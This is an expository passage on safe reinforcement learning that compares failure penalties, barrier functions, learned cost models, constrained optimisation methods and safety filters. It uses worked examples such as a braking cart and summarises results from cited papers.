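A value function V trained with a large enough failure penalty can also be a control barrier function. As with the satellite, a threshold θ then separates viable from unviable states, although in discrete time this separation can require a larger penalty than safety alone does. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, V − θ is a control barrier function of K, the set of viable states, if K is closed and bounded, V is smooth inside K, and the slope of V is not zero at the edge of K.

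The condition on the slope excludes the simplest case, a failure penalty with no task reward, because V is then 0 throughout K and has no slope there. A task reward can give V a slope, but that slope reflects the prospects of earning reward. If the loading bay is beside the wall, for example, V is highest close to the wall, so V − θ has the right sign but its size does not measure the margin of safety.

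Choosing θ can also be hard. In the satellite model with penalties for speed and thrust, the correct threshold lies between −4.54 and −4.53. A threshold of 0 selects a set that excludes some safe states, and the satellite may not be able to stay inside it.

In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) make the threshold easier to choose by training a separate value function only for safety. The only reward is 1 point per step survived, so the optimal value is (1 − ρ*)/(1 − γ), which reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ) in every viable state. If H is the longest possible delay before failure, unviable states are worth at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), and any threshold above this bound, up to 1/(1 − γ), gives a control barrier function. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the threshold can be between 9.6 and 100.

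Tan and colleagues also prove that a learned value function still works if its error stays below γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) everywhere and the threshold leaves room for that error. On a scale of 100, this limit is 45 points for H = 10 and 6.7 points for H = 200, the delay for the cart at the edge of the kernel at 10 m/s.

Their experiments use a threshold of 50. With γ = 0.99, this threshold detects only states from which failure follows within 68 steps. The cart at 20 m can no longer avoid failure, but it has 111 steps left and a value of 67, so the threshold would classify it as safe.

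Their main experiment is CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright without leaving its track. They trained a standard value network for two million steps and tested two changes. The first limits the network's output to the possible range of values, and the second trains it on failed states, where the correct value is known to be 0. Validity is the share of sampled states in which the two barrier conditions hold, and coverage is the share that the network marks as safe. The last column shows how long a random policy survived when the network could override its actions. The figures are averages over five runs.

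| Network | Return of its own policy (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Steps survived by a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 493 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 9.4 |
| Limited output | 500 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 21.3 |
| Training on failed states | 465 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 21.3 |

The standard network's policy balanced the pole almost perfectly, but its values violated the barrier conditions in more than half of the states and protected a random policy for no more than about nine steps. A high return shows only that the values are good enough along the paths the policy takes. With both changes, validity rose to nearly 100%, but some episodes with the random policy still ended in failure.

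Tan and colleagues repeated the test on three simulated walking robots, using fixed datasets. Networks trained on data from random behaviour protected a random policy best on two of the three robots. Expert data gave worse results, probably because an expert rarely visits the states near failure that the network has to recognise.

### Penalties from predicted failure

A designer can also train a model to predict failure and subtract its output from the reward. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed an early version in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They proposed it because agents that learned to avoid a catastrophe would stop encountering it, forget about it and then repeat it. Their method trains a classifier to recognise states that came at most k steps before a catastrophe. The agent subtracts λ times the classifier's output from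 the reward when it updates its value estimates.

The right k depends on the time to failure. For example, the cart that coasts from 30 m leaves the kernel after 20 steps and crashes 131 steps later. With k = 50, the classifier learns to flag only states from which a crash is already unavoidable. With k = 150, it also learns to flag viable states, because the policy at the time crashed from them. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best. The loss in return is at most the total fear penalty that the original best policy would incur, which is small if that policy rarely visits flagged states.

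Another kind of model gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose a function B is never negative, is at least 1 in the failure set, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Then, starting from state s, the average value of B at any later time is at most B(s). Since B is at least 1 for every run that has failed, the probability of ever failing from s is also at most B(s). In the staircase corridor with q = 0.1, the function B(i) = (1/9)ⁱ meets these conditions exactly and gives a bound of 0.0014 at three squares.

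Checking the condition on the average requires a model of the environment. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) learns a generative model of an unknown random environment together with the barrier and the policy. In simulations, its policies stayed safe more often than those of methods that limit an expected cost. Such a bound is only as reliable as the learned model. If a model of the corridor estimates the chance of a slip at 0.05 instead of the true 0.1, the bound at three squares becomes 0.00015, about nine times too low.

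Marzari and colleagues (2025) score the risk of the policy instead of the state. The designer writes safety properties that pair a region of states with an action to avoid there, for example moving forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The violation value is the share of the region in which the policy would choose that action, and the agent receives this value as a penalty. The penalty can therefore be positive before any collision, and it falls gradually as the policy improves.

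The exact share of violations is intractable to compute for large networks, so it is estimated from samples. If none of 1,000 independent samples violates the property, the true share is below 0.46% with 99% confidence. The method still relies on the designer knowing which actions are dangerous. For example, a property that forbids accelerating within 5 m of a wall would miss a cart that is 20 m away but already moving too fast to stop.

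### Spreading one failure label over a whole run

Sometimes the only safety information is a record of past runs and the moment a supervisor stopped each unsafe one. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, convert each run's single label into a cost for every step. They train a sequence model to predict, from the run so far, whether it will end in a violation. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction, and the last step's cost also includes any remainder needed to make the total match the label.

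Suppose the predictions for an unsafe run of four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, plus a correction of 0.1 on the last step, for a total of 1. A constrained algorithm then learns from the same runs with these new costs.

Gelo and colleagues prove that the redistribution leaves the set of allowed policies and the optimal policy unchanged, however inaccurate the predictions are. They argue that each run keeps the same total cost, so each policy keeps the same expected total. This argument uses undiscounted costs, but their definition of the constrained problem discounts them. With γ below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step increases its discounted value. For the cart that coasts from 30 m, the single label at the crash has a discounted cost of 0.22. If the model shifts the whole cost to the step at which the cart leaves the kernel, the discounted cost becomes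 0.82, and a policy that satisfied a limit of 0.3 then violates it.

Discounting can also change the total cost of a safe run. If the prediction rises by 0.5 as the cart approaches the loading bay and falls by 0.5 when it stops 50 steps later, the two costs cancel in a plain sum. With γ = 0.99, their discounted sum is about 0.2, measured from the moment of the rise, so a strict limit would rule out a harmless manoeuvre. A potential-based version, with the prediction as the potential, would avoid both problems, though the designer would have to adjust the limit by a constant.

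The proof also doesn't address what the learner can represent. The redistributed cost depends on the whole run so far, but the policy's cost estimate depends only on the current state and action. Two runs that reach the same state by different routes can receive different costs there, and the estimate has to average them.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard. For each task they collected 5,000 runs from policies trained without regard for safety, and for driving they also used random behaviour and a mixture of the two. Redistribution cut violations to roughly a fifth. On the highway task, the return did not differ significantly from that of an agent without a safety constraint (p = 0.35). With so few training runs, however, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

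Redistributing the costs produced graded estimates, as the method intends. On the highway, the estimated cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic, whereas with the original labels it stayed near zero until the car was about to violate the limit. The gradient depends on the recorded behaviour, since a perfect prediction would measure how likely the recorded drivers were to violate the limit from each situation. A situation that a careful driver could handle therefore looks dangerous if the recorded drivers usually mishandled it. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs capture statistical associations instead of causes, and that data dominated by unsafe runs may produce overly cautious policies. Under their strictest cost limit, the car kept large distances from other vehicles and eventually left the highway.

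## What each kind of term does to exploration

The usual argument for smooth terms is that they let the agent learn before it fails. A failure indicator stays at zero until the agent fails, while a graded term changes earlier, so the agent can learn to turn back in time and should fail less often while it explores. This reasoning holds for a cart that learns only from its own experience and receives a penalty based on its stopping margin. It does not hold if the term measures the wrong thing, and it matters less if the agent already has a model that predicts danger. A penalty can also be so strong that the agent stops attempting the task.

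### Learning from rare failures

If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about 3,000 episodes. One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate well. The relative error of a count of k failures is about 1/√k, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 25 failures, or 25,000 episodes.

A larger penalty does not shorten the wait for a failure. With a penalty of 1,000, this policy loses an average of 1 point per episode. If an agent averages over 100 episodes, nine times out of ten it will see no failure and estimate the loss at 0 points per episode. Otherwise it will estimate the loss at 10 or more.

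*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that, on navigation tasks with scattered obstacles, agents underestimated their future cost early in training and exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. Changing how they explored made little difference on these tasks. On tasks with a speed limit, the exploration strategy had a large effect, and a version that took the cost limit into account stayed within it during training.

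Speed limits are often indicators too. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a binary cost whenever it exceeds the limit. An agent that is learning to run often crosses such a limit and can get back under it by slowing down, so it soon has many examples from both sides. An agent can therefore learn well from an indicator that fires often enough. Crashes are harder to learn from because they are rare and usually end the run.

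Crashes also teach the agent little when they do happen. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) note in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that failures often provide little gradient information, so they don't show the agent how to change its behaviour. Redistributing the cost over earlier steps, as Gelo and colleagues do, helps with this but still requires recorded failures.

Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that any algorithm that learns about safety only from observed costs has to compare safe runs with unsafe ones, so it cannot train without violations. The methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs even for a pendulum with two state variables.

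### Which unsafe actions the agent must rule out

However, the agent does not need to learn about every unsafe action. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers an agent with a fixed nominal policy, which it would follow if safety were no concern. A learned constraint lists the permitted actions in each state. The agent takes the nominal action if the constraint permits it and the closest permitted action otherwise.

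The best safe policy takes the viable action closest to the nominal one. An unviable action is critical if the agent could take it from a viable state and it is at least as close to the nominal action as the best viable action is. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint that permits the best viable actions produces the best safe policy if and only if it excludes every critical action, so it can misclassify all other actions.

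Suppose the cart is 30 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the agent makes one decision per second. The cart must brake at 0.95 m/s² or more to remain viable. If the nominal policy brakes at 0.5 m/s², the best viable action is 0.45 m/s² away from it, and the critical actions are braking rates between 0.05 and 0.95 m/s². The agent never has to learn that coasting or accelerating is fatal here, because it would choose braking at 0.95 m/s² over either.

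This also means the agent needs no special exploration strategy. If the constraint wrongly permits critical actions, an agent that just follows its constrained policy will keep trying them until it learns to exclude them.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy model of a hovering vehicle with one state variable and one action. The agent started with a cautious constraint and trained for 20 episodes of at most ten steps. It failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average, although its constraint still underestimated the set of viable actions by 43%. When they replaced the nominal policy with random actions, every unviable action became critical. The agent then had to learn almost the whole viable set, and its constraint underestimated that set by only 9%.

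The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed nominal policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, and Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical actions change with it. An action the agent could ignore at the start of training may become critical once the agent has learned to drive faster.

The result suggests that a safety term most needs to be accurate where the agent can earn more task reward by leaving the viability kernel. A smooth penalty with the wrong slope at those points can do more harm than one that is wrong across a large region the agent has no incentive to visit.

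### Whether a graded term warns earlier

The slope of a smooth penalty can even lead the agent out of the kernel. If the cart is between two walls 60 m apart, 20 m from the left wall and moving right at 12 m/s, it needs 36 m to stop and has 40 m, so it is still viable. A logarithmic barrier on the distance to each wall is lowest halfway between them. If the cart coasts, it leaves the kernel after 4 m, but the penalty keeps falling for another 6 m. For that half second, the falling penalty rewards the cart for moving deeper into states from which it is certain to crash, whereas a failure indicator would be zero throughout.

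The graded term may also be redundant when the agent has a model that can predict failures. Thomas and colleagues, for example, penalise only failure itself, but their agent can encounter failures in simulation first, so the reward doesn't have to provide early warning.

Few experiments isolate the form of the safety term. In CRAX, the form varies with the type of constraint. For example, touching a solid obstacle incurs a binary cost, while rising above a height limit incurs a cost that grows with the excess height. A difference in results between two such tasks could come from the form of the cost or from the task itself.

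*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. A simulated robot arm has to move its tip to a goal among pillars. The reward contains a collision indicator and a graded term that discourages the tip from approaching the pillars. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without the graded term collapsed to a 100% collision rate.

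The rest of the reward suggests another explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence for the graded term. At each step, the agent loses 0.05 points plus an amount proportional to its distance from the goal. It loses 0.2 points for a collision. If the preliminary runs used these values, the agent would lose at least as much in four more steps as in a collision, so an agent that had not yet found the goal would do better to crash at once. The graded term may have helped only by increasing the penalty for approaching the pillars. In the main experiments, collisions no longer end the episode, which removes the incentive to crash early.

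The comparison by Guerrier and colleagues has the opposite problem, because its graded penalty started too late for a robot heading straight at the obstacle to avoid it. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a well-placed graded term.

### Penalties that stop the agent from exploring

Large penalties can disrupt learning. Value networks usually learn by reducing the squared error of their estimates. Suppose a batch contains 256 transitions, and the network misses a crash penalty of 1,000 on one of them and is off by 1 on each of the others. The crash contributes 1,000,000 to the total squared error, and the other 255 transitions together contribute 255. The update then improves the estimate for the crash at the expense of the estimates for almost all the other transitions.

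An unbounded smooth penalty can have the same effect. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) therefore uses a cost that rises as a drone approaches an obstacle but levels off if the simulated drone goes deep inside it. This penalizes the drone before it collides, without letting the worst violations dominate the gradient.

The method also replaces the total cost of a run with log-mean-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum. Suppose one step in 100 has a cost of 1 and the rest have none. The average cost is 0.01, but

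(1/10) · ln(average of e^(10 × cost)) ≈ 0.54,

so the one dangerous moment still counts. The factor of 10 is an example, and a larger one brings the result closer to the true maximum of 1.

A penalty can also make an agent stop trying before it has learned the task. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points and the agent crashes in 20% of its attempts. Each attempt brings 0.8 × 10 − 0.2p on average, so with any penalty above 40 the agent does better to stay where it is. Practice might reduce the crash rate to 2%, which would make attempts worthwhile for any penalty below 490, but the agent gets no practice once it stops trying.

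*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) links such behaviour to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on later learning. In experiments with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that tries to keep each update within a cost limit, agents with lower limits failed less often but also acted more conservatively. With a limit of 0.01, the agent learned nothing about the task and ended up not moving.

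The task reward has to be strong enough to keep the agent active, or the agent can fall into what *RLVP* (2026) calls the "inaction trap". When a penalty was the only learning signal, task success fell to zero in every training run. The paper recommends penalising only harmful acts, never failures to act, and giving credit for following a rule as well as a penalty for breaking it. Without this credit, agents learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.

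*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) reports the effect of different penalty weights on teams of agents in the video game StarCraft. The table shows results for a battle of eight units against eight, averaged over three training runs. Each lost unit adds 1 to the cost. If the battle ends with enemies alive, the surviving units are normally added to the cost too. The weight, called the price in the paper, sets how much cost matters relative to reward in the policy update.

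| Price of cost | Average cost (maximum 8) | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, 0.54 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A moderate penalty improved both results, presumably because a team that keeps its units alive is more likely to win. At a penalty of 5, the agents avoided combat, so they won nothing and incurred the maximum cost, which the penalty was meant to reduce.

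A designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves, as Chane-Sane and colleagues do with their termination caps. The agent may then fail more often early in training, so this approach suits simulators better than real machines.

Barriers can discourage exploration even if the agent never fails. Suppose the only route to a goal worth 10 points is a passage 0.4 m wide that takes 20 steps to cross. A small robot in the middle is 0.2 m from each wall. A logarithmic barrier of weight 0.1 on each distance subtracts 0.32 points per step, or 6.4 points for the whole crossing. The crossing is still worthwhile, but the robot cannot learn that until it has reached the goal. If it goes five steps in and five steps back out, it loses 3.2 points.

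A failure indicator gives no penalty for the same trip through the passage unless the robot touches a wall. But if the robot touches the walls on most attempts early in training, a large failure penalty will also make it learn to avoid the passage. A potential-based term would offset most of the penalty for entering the passage with positive reward as the robot leaves.

### Barriers on a policy's expected cost

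A barrier can also apply to the policy as a whole instead of the state. The agent then maximises

V₀ + η Σ log Vᵢ,

where V₀ is the policy's expected return, Vᵢ is the amount by which its expected cost stays below the i-th limit (the slack), and η is the weight of the barrier. The gradient of this objective is

∇V₀ + η Σ ∇Vᵢ / Vᵢ.

Each constraint adds a term to the gradient that points toward more slack, weighted by η/Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the constraint's slack. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 when the slack is 1 and 10 when the slack is 0.01. Near a limit, the constraint therefore outweighs the task reward, and the gradient points back into the allowed region.

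A step in the right direction can still overshoot if it is too long. Suppose the task reward pulls the policy towards a limit with a slope of 1, so that the gradient at slack x is η/x − 1. With η = 0.1 and a slack of 0.5, the gradient is −0.8, and a step size of 1 would take the policy 0.3 beyond the limit. At a slack of 0.01, the gradient is +9, and the same step size would move the policy far back from the limit. The curvature, η/x², is 1,000 at that slack and 10 at the best point, x = 0.1. The largest stable step size is inversely proportional to the curvature, so it shrinks with the square of the slack.

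Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search*, prove that suitable steps keep every update within the limits with high probability. Far from a limit, they make the step short enough that the policy loses at most half its slack. Close to a limit, the constraint's part of the gradient dominates and the step moves the policy away. The slack therefore never falls below a fixed fraction of η. If the constraint is equally steep everywhere, this fraction is a quarter.

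*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* extends the guarantee to reinforcement learning. It assumes that the designer has a starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some slack, and that whenever constraints are nearly violated, some change to the policy increases the slack in all of them at once. Without the second assumption, the slack can shrink to the order of e^(−1/η), which is about 0.00005 for η = 0.1. The agent must also estimate the slack and its gradient accurately, which can take a very large number of runs near a constraint's limit.

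In theory, the method needs about 64 times as many samples to halve the error in the final return, compared with 16 times for a method that avoids violations only on average over training. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) call such extra samples the "price of safety" in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These figures are upper bounds, and it is unclear how many of the extra samples are unavoidable.

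In a grid world, the method with adaptive steps kept every policy within its limits without tuning, while two other algorithms did so only after manual tuning of their step sizes. This is useful on a real machine, where trying out step sizes could itself produce unsafe policies.

### Safe on average and safe in every run

The guarantee applies to each policy's expected cost, so individual runs can still fail. Suppose the cost is a failure indicator and the limit on discounted risk is 0.05. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 10 counts for 0.90, so a policy may fail at that step in 5.5% of its runs and still satisfy the limit. Over 10,000 training runs, the agent could fail 550 times even if every policy it used satisfied the constraint.

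A logarithmic barrier on expected failures can enforce a small limit on risk, but it cannot require that the agent never fail. If the limit is zero, the slack equals minus the discounted risk, which is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined even for a perfectly safe policy. A limit close to zero is possible in principle, but the agent then has to estimate the probability of very rare failures before every update.

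### Growing a set of certified states

Luo and Ma set out to avoid every violation during training. Their algorithm, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), starts with a description of the failure set and a policy that is safe but earns little reward. It learns several models of the dynamics and treats their predictions as the set of possible next states. It also learns a barrier certificate, a function h that must meet three conditions:

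- h is zero or more at the starting state.
- h is negative throughout the failure set.
- From any state where h is zero or more, the current policy leads only to predicted states where h is again zero or more.

If the true next state always lies among the predictions, a policy that meets these conditions never fails. Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s),

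where f is a neural network and s₀ is the starting state. B is a smoothed indicator that is close to 0 in typical allowed states and above 1 in the failure set. Since the logarithm is never negative, h is negative wherever B exceeds 1. At the starting state, h is about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31. Training therefore only has to establish the third condition. The algorithm searches for states in the certified set from which the policy might leave it, and adjusts h to remove them.

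To explore, the agent samples several actions from a noisy version of its policy and takes one that the models predict will keep it in the certified set. If none qualifies, it takes the certified policy's own action. The new data improve the models, so the algorithm can certify more states, which gives the agent more room to explore. An extra term in the training objective favors a larger certified set.

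Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the highest rewards lie close to the safety limit. CRABS had no safety violations in any of its four training runs per task, while the four comparison methods had many. Two of those methods had received 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe runs that were not counted in their violation totals. CRABS earned reasonable rewards, though a standard algorithm without safety measures earned more on two of the tasks.

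Luo and Ma also tried a version with a hand-designed, untrained barrier function. It earned low rewards and had many violations. They suspect that the agent sometimes could find no action that kept it in the set marked by this function. A hand-designed state barrier in the reward can have the same weakness.

CRABS shows that an agent can learn some tasks without failing if it starts with a definition of failure and a safe policy, and can predict a short way beyond the states it has visited. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee for the complete algorithm, because the models' predictions may not include the true next state. All their tasks have two to four state variables, and they found it much harder to learn accurate enough models for larger systems.

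### A cost model that misses the danger

CRABS relies on a given description of the failure set. An agent that has to learn the cost from data can miss a danger entirely. Shmueli and Shperberg illustrate this with a one-step problem with two actions. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. The agent learns from a model that predicts rewards correctly but predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, because it has no example of the unsafe event.

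The agent chooses the action with the highest score, which is the predicted reward minus the predicted cost weighted by β. The score is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, whatever the value of β, so the agent chooses the unsafe action. The algorithm then measures a real cost of 1 and raises β, but this doesn't change the agent's choice, so β grows without limit. If the algorithm set β from predicted costs instead, it would not detect the violation.

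This continues only while the model fails to predict the cost. In the example, the unsafe action produces a cost every time, so a model that kept learning from the agent's new experience would normally learn to predict it. The problem is more likely to persist if the action causes harm only once in thousands of attempts, because almost all the new data then match the model's prediction of zero.

In Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, the model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. The underestimate was 33% for the battle of eight against eight and 35% for a simulated running robot with a speed limit. Underestimating every cost by the same factor would do little harm, because their algorithm rescales the predicted costs before it updates the policy, but rescaling can't help if the model predicts zero for every action.

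A graded cost could give the model earlier evidence, since near misses usually happen more often than accidents. The agent could then start improving before the first accident. This works only if the accident has near misses that the designer can measure. The two-action problem has no near misses, so the designer would have to put the danger into the cost model by hand.

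## Constraints and safety filters as alternatives to a reward term

A failure penalty reduces the agent's reward when it fails, so how much risk the agent takes depends on how the penalty compares with the reward it could gain. A constraint instead lets the designer limit the risk directly, for example to a discounted risk of at most 0.01. A safety filter blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

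### A risk budget that no penalty can express

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues give an example with only two actions. One keeps the agent where it is, safe and without reward. The other earns 1 point and takes the agent into the failure set. The discount factor is γ = 0.1, the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, and the agent takes the risky action with probability θ. The reward and the failure both come one step after the choice, so the expected return and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The constrained problem is

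maximise 0.1θ subject to 0.1θ ≤ 0.01,

and its solution is θ = 0.1.

Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the agent receives one step after it enters the failure set. Its penalised return is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and its discounted risk is 0.1, ten times the limit. If p is above 10, it never takes the risky action and gives up the return the limit would have allowed. At p = 10 the penalised return is zero for every θ, so an agent that always fails scores the same as one that never fails or one that takes the risk a tenth of the time. Changing the limit doesn't help. A limit of 0.05 raises the best θ to 0.5, but the matching penalty is still 10.

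An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and randomising is optimal only between actions of equal value. A constrained process, however, generally needs a randomised policy to use up its budget exactly. By duality, there is a penalty for which at least one optimal policy also solves the constrained problem, but the other optimal policies may not solve it, and a learning algorithm may return any of them.

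The same thing happens with the two policies compared earlier, which had returns of 50 and 10 and discounted risks of 0.01 and 0.001. If these are the only two policies and the limit is 0.0055, the agent does best by choosing between them with a coin toss at the start of each run, for an average return of 30. No penalty makes the coin toss better than both policies.

Massiani and colleagues restrict this argument to finitely many states and actions. If the agent can instead vary its risk continuously, say by driving a little faster, and each further gain in return requires a larger increase in risk than the last, then every penalty determines one level of risk. The designer still has to find the penalty that produces the risk level set by the limit.

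None of this applies when the tolerated risk is zero, because the problem is then an ordinary decision process restricted to viable actions. Such a process has a deterministic optimal policy, and a large enough failure penalty recovers that policy. A fixed penalty therefore suits a designer who tolerates no risk but is poorly suited to one with a risk budget.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

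Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let the training process set its size. After each round, the algorithm measures the cost C of the current policy, compares it with the limit η and updates the weight λ of the cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − η)),

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose this rule updates the penalty in the two-action example, with α = 1, and the agent always switches to the best policy for the current penalty. When the penalty is below 10, the agent's cost is 0.1 and each update raises the penalty by 0.09. When it is above 10, the agent's cost is 0 and each update lowers the penalty by 0.01. The agent therefore takes the risky action in about one round out of ten, and its average cost over training is 0.01, exactly the limit. But each policy used in training either always fails or never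 fails, and the designer will deploy only one of them. Real learners change more gradually and pass through mixed policies, but their costs can still swing above and below the limit. Some variants add terms to the update to damp these swings.

A limit of zero removes the swings because C can't be negative, so λ can only rise. But Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the result then depends heavily on the starting weight. If it is too small, the agent may remain unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may stay overcautious permanently. An oversized penalty does no harm in the exact theory, so the overcaution comes from the learning process rather than the objective.

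Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) does not need a penalty weight. When a policy exceeds the limit, CPO's update leaves out the reward and reduces the cost as much as one small policy change allows. Wagner and colleagues show how this can fail. For example, a robot might be able to enter a room where one action is harmless and earns a reward, and another does damage. An untrained robot acts at random there, so entering less often reduces the cost. CPO never raises the probability of entering above its starting value, even though the robot could have learned to act safely inside.

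Their own method, SB-TRPO, also computes the largest cost reduction that a small policy change can achieve, but it requires only a fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments. It uses the rest of the change to improve the reward. In practice, it mixes the step that is best for reward with the step that is best for cost. If the reward step would raise the cost by 0.2 and the cost step would lower it by 1, the cost step must make up 79% of the mixture to lower the cost by 0.75. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the exact version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost.

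They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, each with a cost limit of zero, on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table shows three of the tasks and three of the other methods, two of them Lagrangian. Safe return counts the return of any run with a violation as zero. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Circle: runs without violation | Circle: safe return | Goal: runs without violation | Goal: safe return | Hopper: runs without violation | Hopper: safe return |
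|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 66% | 1.4 | 100% | 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 45% | 1.2 | 58% | 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 75% | 0.23 | 60% | 72 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.73 | 100% | 880 |

In the Goal task, where a simulated car has to reach targets among hazards, SB-TRPO earned a useful return but violated the constraint in a third of its runs. CPO was safer but earned no useful return. When Wagner and colleagues relaxed the limit to 15 for the other methods, these became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates limit every method's performance on the harder tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

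### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is such a safeguard. Take the cart 30 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, with maximum braking of 2 m/s² and one decision per second:

1. The policy proposes an action, in this case coasting.
2. The filter predicts the next state, which is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s.
3. It checks whether this state belongs to a set of safe states. The cart would need 25 m to stop, so it does not.
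4. The filter substitutes a safe action. It can use a fixed fallback, such as full braking, or the safe action closest to the proposal, which is braking at 0.95 m/s².
5. The cart carries out the substitute, and the learning algorithm records the reward and the next state.

Had the policy proposed braking at 1 m/s², the filter would have let it through unchanged.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built an early filter of this kind, which they called a safety layer. It learns how strongly each action affects a safety signal, such as the position of a ball, within one step. If g is this effect and e is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit, the layer subtracts

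g · e/(gᵀg)

from the action. For a ball at 0.88 with a limit of 0.9, suppose each unit of velocity moves it 0.04 per step. A proposed velocity of 1 would take it to 0.92, so e is 0.02 and the layer reduces the velocity by 0.5.

Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with a reward term on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship. The reward term was an indicator with a margin, which gave a fixed penalty for entering a band along the boundary. They tried six band widths. With every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task with no clear trend. With the safety layer, none of the ten training runs per task had a violation.

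The comparison was less favorable to the reward term than it appears. It varied the width of the penalty band but not the size of the penalty. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty was 1,000 points, equal to the reward for reaching the target, and touching a wall ended the episode. If the agent received this penalty at every step in the band, a spaceship that drifted into it would lose fewer points by hitting the wall at once than by turning back slowly. This may be why the penalty produced very negative returns in these tasks. The safety layer also had 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to learn from beforehand. Those episodes could end in violations, but its violation count excludes them.

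Looking one step ahead works only if the agent can correct its course quickly. Dalal and colleagues therefore made the layer intervene slightly before the real boundary. For the cart, a margin of 5 m would be enough up to a speed of about 4.5 m/s, but at 10 m/s the cart would still cross the boundary.

### Training behind a perfect filter

Engineers often assume that a filter costs performance, since it restricts what the agent can try. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run. They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the largest safe set:

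- Whatever the policy proposes, the filter outputs a safe action.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter does not change it.

The largest safe set is the viability kernel, extended to random dynamics by requiring that no possible outcome leads out of it. The theorem also assumes that this set is closed and nonempty, that every training episode starts inside it, that the reward is bounded, and that the dynamics, reward and filter do not change over time.

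Under these assumptions, the agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return achievable with the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

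A learner trained behind a perfect safety filter can reach the best return of any safe policy without knowing that the filter exists. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so that return remains available, and it lets only safe actions through, so no policy can get a higher return. The guarantee applies only to the policy and filter together, because if the designer removes the filter after training, nothing prevents the policy from carrying out the unsafe actions that the filter used to block.

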